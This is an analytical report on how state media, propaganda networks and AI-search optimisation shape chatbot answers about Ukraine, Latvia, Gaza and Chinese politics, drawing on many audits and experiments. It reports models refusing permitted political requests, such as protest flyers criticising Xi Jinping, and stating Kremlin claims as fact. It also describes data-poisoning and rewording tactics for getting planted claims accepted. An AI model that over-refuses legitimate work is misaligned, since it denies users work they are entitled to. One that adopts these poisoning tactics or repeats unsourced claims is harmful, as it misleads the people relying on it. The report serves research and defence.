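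State media that address foreigners can have a similar effect in English. Li and colleagues analysed a sample containing 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the factual statements. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. The gap was much smaller in the two countries' own languages, with about 31,000 articles in Russian and 18,000 in Ukrainian. The sample leaves out private newspapers and other countries' media, which give English readers and models many other accounts of the annexation.

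The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. That is fair for the state media they studied, but the Social Design Agency's plans and Israel's contracts show that some governments or their contractors have since begun to try. The findings also give governments a new reason to keep control of the press, because that control may now influence what language models tell foreigners.

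### When the government regulates the developer

China also influences chatbots more directly, by telling companies what their models may say. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before releasing a service that could influence public opinion.

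Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, repeating each question in 100 conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models' answers were worse than a refusal. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

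If slanted training data were the main cause of the refusals, Chinese models should be much more willing to answer in English than in Chinese. Pan and Xu did find more refusals in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics, so they weren't simply less capable.

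The study is observational, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the rules took effect, which fits their explanation. But one model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its lower refusal rate.

A refusal is easy for users to notice, while a fluent answer that leans towards the government is not. A regulated developer may produce both. In the replication, DeepSeek V4 Pro shows only a small language gap, with the Chinese answer winning 59% of comparisons about China. *Model Audit*, which reports this result, attributes the small gap to the model's English answers, which are already strongly favourable and describe the political system as "whole-process people's democracy".

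*Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compares models with one another in the same language. It gives each model a strength s in each language, so that the chance of model A's answer being more favourable than model B's is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength was about 40 times the average, which means that its answer would be more favourable than an average model's about 40 times out of 41. Comparing only languages would have made this model look like one of the least affected.

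Running a Chinese model outside China doesn't necessarily remove its censorship. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites a study that found censorship persisted in DeepSeek-R1, an earlier open model, when researchers ran it on their own computers.

American models can also behave as if another country's speech laws applied to them. For the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want*, researchers in Australia asked ten commercial models, most of them American, to write material criticising governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned Thai and Cambodian laws against insulting the king in its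 reasoning.

But two of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests, so training on the web doesn't make such refusals unavoidable. Nicolas Suzor, who wrote about the study for the board, stresses in the Digital Constitutionalism Network's *DCN Member Nicolas Suzor on How AI May Be Globalising Restrictions* that the study doesn't establish the cause. Possible causes include biased training data and safety rules that interact badly.

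### State media as a source for retrieval

State media can also influence a model through the articles it retrieves to answer a question. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asked in English and in the languages of the countries that claim them. Four models read the state media articles that most closely matched each question, then chose which country the territory belongs to.

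In one version of the test, the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in. A Russian question about Crimea, for example, retrieved only articles from Russian outlets. This version made answers differ most between languages, particularly when the articles were in English. For two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, answers in the language of the country that controls the territory then agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often as answers in the other claimants' languages. Oddly, a country's English articles had more effect than those in its own language. Governments may make their case more forcefully to foreigners, or models may accept claims more readily in English, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

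When the models received articles from all the claimants together, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia. Overall, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 settings and raised it in two. Li and colleagues treat this agreement as a measure of factual accuracy, which is debatable when the facts are in dispute. The measure also almost guarantees that models score well when they retrieve from Wikipedia.

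The four models date from 2024, and in these tests they could retrieve only state media. A real search engine would usually return newspapers and encyclopedias as well, though the mix depends on the language. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the difference partly to the sources available in each language.

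## How chatbots with web search come to cite state sources

A chatbot that searches in Mandarin has different pages to choose from than one that searches in English, but in either language it cites only a handful. Before a state outlet's article appears as a link under an answer, the system has to run a search, the search has to find the article, and the model has to pick it. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

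P(cited) = P(system searches) × P(page found, if it searches) × P(page cited, if found)

In one of those studies, ChatGPT searched the web for 42.2% of its answers to a small set of Swiss questions. If a search finds a given article one time in ten and the model cites 28% of what it finds, the article is cited in just over 1% of answers (0.42 × 0.10 × 0.28). A publisher has little influence over whether the model searches, but more over whether the search finds its article and whether the model cites it.

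### From the question to the search terms

Chatbots rarely send the user's own words to the search engine. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers. Google's *AI features and your website* describes a "query fan-out", in which its AI search tools run several related searches for one question.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded these hidden searches from the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser. They asked two of the four versions they studied 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, 20 times each. GPT-5.5 in "Instant" mode averaged 1.45 searches per answer and never searched for the user's exact wording. GPT-5.4 in "Thinking" mode averaged nearly 12, and more than half of its later searches were restricted to a particular website.

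Rewriting can also change the language of the search query. When users asked in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English about 70% of the time. An English search misses most Chinese-language state media but can find China Daily or CGTN, which publish in English for foreigners. GPT-5.2 Instant nearly always searched in both languages, so a new version can change which country's outlets a user sees. The researchers didn't test Russian or any other language.

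### What gets a page found and cited

Martinez concludes that the most reliable influences on what a chatbot cites are how closely a page matches the question and how high it ranks in the search results. Slanted questions can therefore favour state outlets. Suppose a user asks when "the Kiev regime" will surrender. Russian officials and state media use that phrase constantly, while most other outlets use it only in quotations. If the chatbot keeps the phrase when it rewrites the question as a search query, Russian pages will rank higher.

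An outlet that publishes a lot has more chances to match the system's searches. If each article has a 1% chance of turning up, and the chances are independent, an outlet with one article appears in 1% of searches and an outlet with 100 articles appears in 63%. The real gain must be smaller, because articles about the same event tend to match the same searches. But Jiang and colleagues found that websites recur more reliably than pages. Two runs of the same question on GPT-5.5 Instant shared 29% of their pages and 40% of their websites.

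A page's recency seems to have little effect on whether chatbots cite it. When the researchers compared cited pages with uncited ones, the cited page was newer about 54% of the time, which they couldn't distinguish from chance. Their questions were general, though. For a question about a missile strike that morning, only pages published since the strike can help, and a state news agency that publishes within minutes may briefly have little competition.

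GPT-5.5 Instant found about 23 pages per answer and cited 6.5, counting some supporting pages that users don't see as separate links. It cited 19% of the pages ranked below fifteenth in its results, so a state outlet can be cited without topping them. Cited pages also tended to come with longer extracts, with about 17% of cited extracts having at least 500 characters, against 2% of uncited ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a long extract may give the model enough evidence to write from, but they haven't shown that length causes citation.

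### Free pages and blocked crawlers

If long extracts do help, publishers who give their text away have an advantage. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, attributes much of the state media in chatbots' citations to paywalls and blocked crawlers. It cites the public relations firm BuzzStream's finding that 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching their pages to answer questions. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites told at least one AI crawler not to visit any of their pages, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Some of the sites in the 2025 study may block only crawlers that collect training data, in which case chatbots can still find them in a search.

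In late 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan for its own audit, ending each with "Cite your sources." "State-aligned" media appeared in 57% of answers. This figure depends heavily on Al Jazeera, which FDD counts because Qatar funds it, though other analysts might leave it out. The audit also can't isolate the effect of free access, because Al Jazeera, which is free, is also very large, publishes in several languages and covers Gaza closely.

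Martinez cites a study in which 27% of the domains that Google's own AI Overviews cited were missing from Google's top 100 results. That makes it less telling than FDD suggested that Claude cited a Pravda page on casualties in Ukraine when no such page appeared in Google's first 100 results for the same question.

### Data voids

A lack of competing pages helps a state source more than anything it can do to its own pages. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) introduced the term "data void" for searches where the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The paper is about people using search engines, but a chatbot that searches on a user's behalf runs into the same gaps. Its user sees a finished answer instead of the poor list of results that might have made them suspicious.

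An operator can create a void by inventing an event. Sadeghi notes that before January 2025, searches for the name Jepp Hansen led only to an obscure nineteenth-century Danish American immigrant. After Russian state media announced the death of a pilot by that name, a search would find their story and its copies. No newspaper had reported that the pilot didn't exist, because nobody had a reason to. Fact-checkers can shrink the void by publishing a denial, but they can't start until the story is out.

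Propagandists can also build a false claim around something real but obscure. Storm-1516, the Russian operation that invents news, accused President Zelensky of using stolen aid to buy the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus and a yacht called My Legacy. A search for Zelensky alone finds a great deal of reporting. If the user adds the hotel's name, most of that reporting drops out and the accusation makes up a much larger share of the results.

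New terms work in a similar way. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* discusses manipulators who built "an ecology" of pages around a phrase, so that anyone who looked it up would keep finding more of them. But people have to hear the phrase before they can look it up. Martinez describes a preprint on 112 start-ups that illustrates the problem. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products when users named them, but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions. So an operator who plants a term probably also has to spread it on social media.

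State sources have much less opportunity to influence chatbots' answers about well-covered events. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, all except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. But an event can be well covered in one language and hardly at all in another. Sadeghi cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda pages in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) argues that gaps in coverage, rather than manipulation, explain most references to Kremlin-linked sites, but others dispute this.

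### Writing pages for chatbots to cite

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the trade of getting chatbots to cite clients' pages. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), GEO consultants most often advise adding question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes, author information and structured data (machine-readable labels). The Hanover Institute, the site that an American contractor runs for Israel, follows this kind of advice by phrasing every headline as a question.

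The statistic the industry cites most, that GEO can raise a page's visibility by "up to 40%", comes from the paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that named the practice. They gave an older OpenAI model the top five Google results for each of 10,000 questions, rewrote one of the five pages in various ways and measured the share of the answer credited to that page, giving more weight to text near the beginning. Adding quotations to a page raised its share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%.

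That effect is real, but the experiment used only pages that had already been found. Martinez points to later work that tested more of the process. C-SEO Bench tried rewriting methods across several subjects, and only three of 54 combinations of method and subject brought a significant gain. None of the three involved answering questions. In SAGEO Arena, which included the search itself, with 171,003 documents, rewriting the body of a page to earn citations made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6% less likely to be cited at the end.

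Martinez found no technique that had a stable effect, across platforms and over time, on whether chatbots find a page. This is a good reason to doubt contractors who promise governments results. But the tests mostly compared a page with competent rivals, which may not exist in a data void, and gains shrank as more of the rivals used the same methods. The original experiment also did not strictly require the added quotations and statistics to be true, so a propagandist who invents them might do as well as a publisher who looks them up.

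### Three hundred answers about the war in Ukraine

Citation audits measure the result of all these steps. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). The researchers wrote 15 questions, three each on peace talks, military recruitment, refugees, war crimes and NATO. In each set, one question was neutral, one was biased, and one demanded material to support a fixed opinion, which ISD calls malicious. On peace talks, the neutral question was about the main obstacles to peace, and the biased one was about why Ukraine was refusing to end the war. In the malicious one, a supposed journalist requested details of how Ukraine and NATO were dragging the war out for profit. The researchers put every question to each chatbot in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which produced 300 answers.

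Nearly 18% of the answers cited at least one source that ISD attributes to the Russian state, a category that covers official channels, state media and covert sites. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones, with 100 answers in each group. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 11% to 24% about one time in 60, and a gap as wide as 11% to 18% about one time in six. The true uncertainty is larger because each group of 100 answers came from only five questions.

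Some of the increase must come from chatbots doing what the user asked. Evidence that NATO is prolonging the war for profit exists mainly in Russian outlets, so a search for it will mostly return those outlets. Gemini sometimes declined to answer such questions and cited the fewest state sources. ChatGPT cited the most, although the count excludes the pro-Russian influencers on X whom Grok often quoted.

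The language of the question made little difference. State sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. Most of the sources cited in Spanish and Italian answers were in English, as would be expected if the chatbots often searched in English. When the researchers asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited the same English RT article each time, republished on an Azerbaijani website.

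### The election in Latvia

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran a much larger audit and included the language that ISD had left out. They collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews, and compared them with answers about that year's Swedish election. This table shows how many answers cited at least one source that a "hostile" state owns or influences. The detailed Swedish figures come from Defence24:

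| Language | Latvian election | Swedish election |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 20.9% |
| English | 9.8% | at most 0.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | – |
| Swedish, Arabic, Somali | – | at most 0.6% each |

The country a question is about matters as well as the language it is asked in. English answers about Latvia cited these sources at least 16 times as often as English answers about Sweden. The most likely reason is that Russian institutions have published far more about Latvia, where a large minority speaks Russian, than about Sweden. The rates by topic fit this explanation. For Russian speakers, answers on history, language and minorities had one of the highest rates, 54.3%. Such a source was cited in 80% of answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers, and in 56.7% of answers to a neutral question about minority-language rights.

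Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile sources most often on well-documented topics, so a simple data void can't explain the citations. The assistants mostly cited established publishers such as Russia's foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and Ruwiki, the Kremlin-friendly copy of Wikipedia. Despite its volume, the Pravda network supplied only 44 of 4,531 hostile citations, or 1%. Some AI companies may have blocked its domains after the publicity of 2025, so the figure doesn't show how often assistants would cite it without such blocks.

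Because the rate didn't rise before the vote, the researchers mostly blame retrieval rather than coordinated interference. A flat rate is good evidence against a late campaign, but weaker evidence against a steady one that began years earlier. The researchers also describe Latvia's Russian-language media as partly a product of Moscow's long effort to influence Russian speakers abroad.

The centre's director had given a different account two months earlier. bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026), an article on a Russian-language Latvian news site, quotes Jānis Sārts as saying that someone had most likely poisoned language models deliberately in connection with the election. In support, he said that a test in another country, which the article doesn't name, had produced nothing similar. The Swedish figure of 20.9% greatly weakens that argument, unless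 he meant a different country. The published study deserves more weight because it uses far more data than his remarks appear to have been based on.

The assistants differed widely. Among answers in Russian about Latvia, 57.5% of Gemini's cited a hostile source, as did 41.4% of Claude's, 20% of Google AI Overviews' and 16.8% of OpenAI Search's. These rates partly reflect how many links each assistant provides. If 5% of an assistant's links led to such sources, about 10% of answers with two links would include at least one, as would about 40% of answers with ten links. Martinez notes that ChatGPT tends to cite fewer sources than its rivals and to draw more on each.

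Audit results also depend on which version of a product is tested. When Euronews (2026) reported in July that chatbots were citing propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions, OpenAI objected that the study had used a retired model available only to developers. The objection has some merit. Jiang and colleagues ran the same questions through OpenAI's developer service and Google Search, which together returned only 26% of the pages that ChatGPT's website cited with GPT-5.5.

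### Links and the truth of an answer

A citation count gives every link to a state source the same weight. If a user asks what the Russian government says about Latvia's language laws, the Russian foreign ministry is the right source, and an answer that quotes and attributes it is accurate. An answer that presents the ministry's accusations as established fact gets the same score, while one that repeats a Russian falsehood from a website with no visible tie to the state scores zero.

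The cited page may not support the sentence beside it. Martinez cites a 2023 audit of four AI search engines in which only 74.5% of citations supported the statement they accompanied. A 2026 study found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. These rates cover all kinds of sources, but because of such mismatches an auditor can't infer what an answer says from its links.

In an example from FDD's memo, ChatGPT told the researchers that Israel controlled more than 50% of the Gaza Strip, and linked to an Al Jazeera article with 70% in its headline and a Palestinian site that gave 81%. FDD calls this a factual divergence, but all three numbers could be right, because Al Jazeera's figure covers "no-go zones" and the Palestinian site's includes areas under displacement orders. Either way, ChatGPT's answer was more cautious than the sources it cited.

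*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) proposes measuring separately whether a chatbot cites a page and whether the page contributes wording, evidence or facts to the answer. The second is hard to measure from outside, because similar wording may mean that the model used the page or that it had already learned the same facts in training. Martinez suggests asking the same question with and without the page in the search results and comparing the answers.

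## How models weigh and reword what they retrieve

When a search returns an article from a state news agency, a model can treat it in at least five ways. It can ignore the article, repeat its claim to rebut it, attribute the claim to the agency with a warning, attribute it without a warning, or state the claim as fact.

### Eight answers about one village

GDI, the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk, tested two models with web search, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. It asked about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region that Russia's Ministry of Defence said its troops had "liberated" in July 2026. GDI put this question to Mistral eight times. The answer changed every time, and GDI sorted the results into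 four kinds:

| GDI's label | What Mistral answered |
|---|---|
| Clean | The available sources contain no evidence that Russia has taken the village. |
| Flagged | The ministry claims the village, but Russian claims are sometimes exaggerated and independent confirmation can take time. |
| No judgment | According to the ministry, Russian forces have taken control. |
| Presented as true | Russia has taken control. The ministry announced it, and nothing recent indicates that Ukrainian forces have retaken the village. |

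The third and fourth answers contain nearly the same information, and both name the ministry. The third attributes the claim to the ministry with the words "according to". The fourth opens by stating the capture as fact and cites the ministry's announcement only as support. Its final sentence treats the lack of news about a Ukrainian counter-attack as further evidence, although there would be no recapture to report if the village had never fallen.

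GDI says flatly that Russia did not take Volnoye, but the answers show only that the models found no confirmation from outside Russia. That lack of confirmation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search for "Volnoye", a Russian name, could miss independent reports that confirm or deny the capture. A monitoring group that uses Ukrainian names would probably list the village as Vilne.

The clean answer isn't obviously the best, either, because a user who had already seen the ministry's announcement would learn more from the flagged one. Claude gave a fuller version of the flagged answer. It attributed the claim to the ministry, said that every report it had found came from the state outlets Sputnik and TASS, and listed the Ukrainian and independent sources it had searched for confirmation without finding any.

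### How often the two models added a warning

Each model gave 128 answers to questions about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%, but the two differed greatly in what they added. This table covers only the answers that repeated a claim. Its middle row is the remainder after GDI's two published figures:

| Treatment of the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
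|---|---|---|
| Flagged or contradicted | 60% | 20% |
| Repeated without judgment | 12% | 32% |
| Presented as true | 28% | 48% |

Claude presented a contested claim as true in about one in five of all 128 answers, and Mistral did so in about one in three. These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because GDI chose subjects where it expected the models to do badly. Repeated answers to one question also carry less information than answers to separate questions would.

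Claude read more Russian state-aligned pages than Mistral did, including some from the main state outlets. GDI never saw Mistral read TASS, RT or Sputnik, yet Mistral stated more of the claims as fact. One possible reason is that a claim's source is clear on TASS's own site but not in a copy on an unfamiliar news site. But the models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation.

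The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports a similar ranking from the Institute of the Estonian Language, which put 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives to 60 models. Anthropic's Claude models came top, and Mistral's finished in the bottom third. A Claude model scored the answers and may have favoured those like its own, although experts from Propastop, an organisation that tracks disinformation, validated the scoring.

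### Relevance and the wording of the question

To find out why a model follows one text rather than another, researchers give it texts that disagree and see which one its answer matches. An early example is *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), which used real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers showed a model two paragraphs at a time, one supporting "yes" and one "no", and calculated each paragraph's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

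They then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone left the win rate unchanged or lowered it, but a line at the top saying the text was about the user's question raised it substantially. If current models behave the same way, the question headlines on the Hanover Institute's site could help it twice, first when the search engine looks for matching pages and again when the model chooses between them.

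One reason for caution is that the models are long obsolete. Even among them, a paragraph's similarity to the question predicted its win rate less strongly for GPT-4 than for the others. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and dates and told the models to use only the text supplied, so the models had little basis for favouring a medical journal over a blog.

The question can also influence the answer. *MillStone* (2025) points out that some prompts in the aspartame experiment may have pushed models strongly towards one side, and ISD's audit found more Russian state sources when the question was slanted. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) separates the user's opinion from other influences by attributing the same false claim to different sources. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but an apparently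 credible outside source swayed them far more often than the user's belief did.

Models were particularly likely to follow a claim that appeared to be the official output of a lookup tool. Search results also reach a model as tool output. A page that anyone could have written is much less official than a record from a lookup tool, but it may gain some authority from arriving in the same way.

### Authority, popularity and reliability

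In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation, such as a date of birth. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources. The models generally preferred government bodies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

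The government bodies in this experiment were neutral offices such as a civil registry, which is a sensible source for a date of birth. A model that extends the same preference for government sources to a defence ministry at war will give the ministry's account of a battle more weight than it deserves.

*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) offers some evidence that a prestigious source can make models more receptive to even a clearly false claim. Four models moved slightly towards such claims as the named source became more prestigious, up to the World Health Organization. But when a claim was worded in absolute terms, more prestigious sources moved the models further away from it.

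It is easier to tell a ministry from a stranger than a reliable newspaper from an unreliable one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could distinguish reliable from unreliable sources, using 132 real news sites. Each model answered a question with a number, was told that one of the sites gave a different number, and answered again. A model that trusted reliable sites more should have changed its answer more for them. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was only 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the site's popularity was 0.07, also tiny.

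Newer models were better at keeping a correct answer when given a wrong number: GPT-5 kept it 92% of the time, against 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their scores for weighing reliability were almost equally poor, at 0.032 and 0.026. This suggests that better models resist propaganda mainly when they already know the facts, which these models did not in the case of Volnoye.

The models have some knowledge of which sites are unreliable. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models agreed with NewsGuard on between 85% and 97% of the sites it considers unreliable. One of them also classed a third of the reliable sites as unreliable, so its high score came partly from a general tendency to class sites that way. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to rate the site before answering again, the correlation with actual reliability rose only to about 0.09. The correlation with the models'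 own ratings was 0.46. So the models misjudged some sites, and their answers followed even their own ratings only loosely.

The experiment used numbers multiplied or divided by two or three, so it can't show how models weigh a slanted account of a war. A model told that "the site says 40" may also treat the claim as hearsay from the user, but the results were similar when the researchers presented it to two models as a retrieved snippet. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion from fact-checking tests, in which ordinary retrieval systems treated all the documents they found as equally valid.

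### When copies count as confirmation

A journalist who finds one agency report in three newspapers has one source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models count it as three. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and presented them as reports from invented news outlets. Since nobody has written about these people, the models couldn't check the claims against anything they had learned, much as with the invented pilot Jepp Hansen. The table shows how many of the false claims each model accepted as true:

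| What the model read | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three rewordings, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

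The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation, and a note giving the copies' common source made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, and it accepted none of the copied claims once the note was added. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, and nobody attaches such a note on the web. An operator who has a language model reword each article would get claims accepted even by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

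Copies of a report also reduced doubt, which most chatbots can express instead of choosing between true and false. When phi4 could answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims after one report and 4% after three copies. But more copies didn't always persuade models more. With ten copies, Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted only about half of the claims.

It's less clear whether models respond to the number of outlets or only to repetition. Schuster and colleagues showed models a table from a government body and a conflicting table from a social media user, then repeated the second table under the same user's name. All 13 models switched to the user's version, an average shift of about 30 percentage points. But Metales and colleagues found that three copies from a single outlet had no persuasive effect on Llama 3.2, a small model that Schuster and colleagues had also tested. One important difference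 is that the first study made models choose between two conflicting versions, while the second gave the model only one, which it could reject.

Both experiments used short, artificial claims, and *Copies Are Not Confirmations* is a preprint, but in both, models were poor at recognising when several pages derived from one source. This weakness matters for the Pravda network's copies because a search may return several pages that all derive from one Telegram post.

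### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, studies an operation that made one source look like many. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it.

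The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and questioned five models about them in English, German and French. They collected about 3,000 answers, an average of four for each combination of narrative, model and language. According to Euronews, 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Another 16.6% served the foundation's purpose by endorsing its claims, repeating them uncritically or presenting them as a legitimate part of a debate. The remaining 30.9% discussed the material without telling the user where it came from.

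The last group is hard to interpret. It would include an answer that took an undisputed fact about Ukraine's power cuts from the foundation's website, and it might also include one that repeated part of a false story. Both conceal the source, but only the second misinforms the user about Ukraine.

Some answers in the study were plainly bad. When asked whether processed human flesh was going to Ukrainian military warehouses and shops, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that it was. Mistral Small 3.2 supported a story about President Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining and cited a supposed months-long investigation by the foundation. Mistral told Euronews that the study had tested raw models rather than its finished assistant, which has its own reasoning and checks the context. OpenAI objected that its model had been retired. Both objections are fair points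 about the rates.

Claims about human flesh in meat products should be easy to doubt, but a claim that troops have captured a village sounds like ordinary war news, so a model has less reason to question it. This could partly explain why the models in GDI's test presented claims as true more often, though the two studies also used different models and scoring.

Miller attributes the foundation's success partly to its style. Its articles contain many statistics, few hedges and invented chains of attribution, and he thinks models mistake these features for authority. He may be right about current models, but Wan and colleagues found that similar features had no effect on a text's win rate in 2024, and counting them on a website doesn't show that they caused its success. His other explanation, repetition across sites, has better experimental support. The models' answers cited the foundation's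 content through 437 different links on a group of sites that reinforced one another, and the experiments with copies suggest that this kind of repetition works.

### Accurate attribution in a misleading answer

GDI accepts that a chatbot may cite even a sanctioned site if it names the source and puts the claim in context. Naming the source is easier than providing the context. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Foundation to Battle Injustice, a human rights organisation, found after a long investigation that officials were mining cryptocurrency." The foundation did publish this, so the attribution is correct. But "human rights organisation" is the foundation's description of itself, and "found" implies that the claim is true. The sentence also leaves out Prigozhin and the sanctions, which would probably matter more to a reader than the length of the investigation.

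*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several ways in which sourcing can tilt a text. One is biased labelling, which means giving preferred sources more respectable titles. Another is vague attribution. A chatbot that changes "the Russian Defence Ministry said" to "reports indicate" removes the source, which a reader needs in order to judge the claim. The choice of verb has a similar effect. A ministry that "confirmed" the capture of a village sounds as though it had settled a question that someone else had raised.

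Attribution doesn't make up for an omission either. An answer could correctly quote the ministry as saying that its troops took three villages in a week, but not mention that Ukrainian troops retook two of them the next day.

A warning can be too general to help. "Russian claims are sometimes exaggerated" applies equally to every claim the ministry makes, so it doesn't help the reader assess this one. Claude's warning about Volnoye was more useful because it was specific, and a sceptical reader could look up the sources in which Claude had found nothing.

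### "Conflicting reports"

When the retrieved pages disagree, a cautious model may write that reports conflict and summarise each side. That is often the best answer to a question such as whether Crimea is part of Russia, and it also suits some unresolved questions of fact.

For other questions it creates false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one of them. For example, a chatbot could have written that Russian media had reported the death of the Danish instructor Jepp Hansen and that Denmark's military disputed it. Both statements would be accurate, but Hansen never existed. Giving them equal weight makes a fabrication look like an open question, which may be all the fabricator wanted.

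Developers have good reasons for training models to present several views. A person familiar with Anthropic told Euronews that the company's model presents a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. Wan and colleagues considered it reasonable for a system to summarise both sides of the aspartame question instead of choosing one. This policy works well if every perspective deserves to be included. If a propagandist can add one by publishing it on enough websites, the model has to filter them, and the experiments on source reliability suggest that it does this badly.

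Some models also pick a side when they should decline to. Schuster and colleagues let their models answer "can't be answered", but most still usually picked a side, although the tables offered no real basis for a decision. A chatbot may therefore present a settled question as open, or make the opposite mistake, depending on the model and the wording of the question.

A clear rebuttal avoids false balance but still repeats the false claim. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites 2020 research in which a false position swayed its audience even when it came with a fact-check. If that applies to chatbots, some of the 52% of answers that Demos counted as rejections may have swayed readers slightly toward the foundation's claims. But the Demos researchers built their questions around those claims, so a real user who asked them would already have come across the story.

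## Why audits disagree, and whether planted content is the cause

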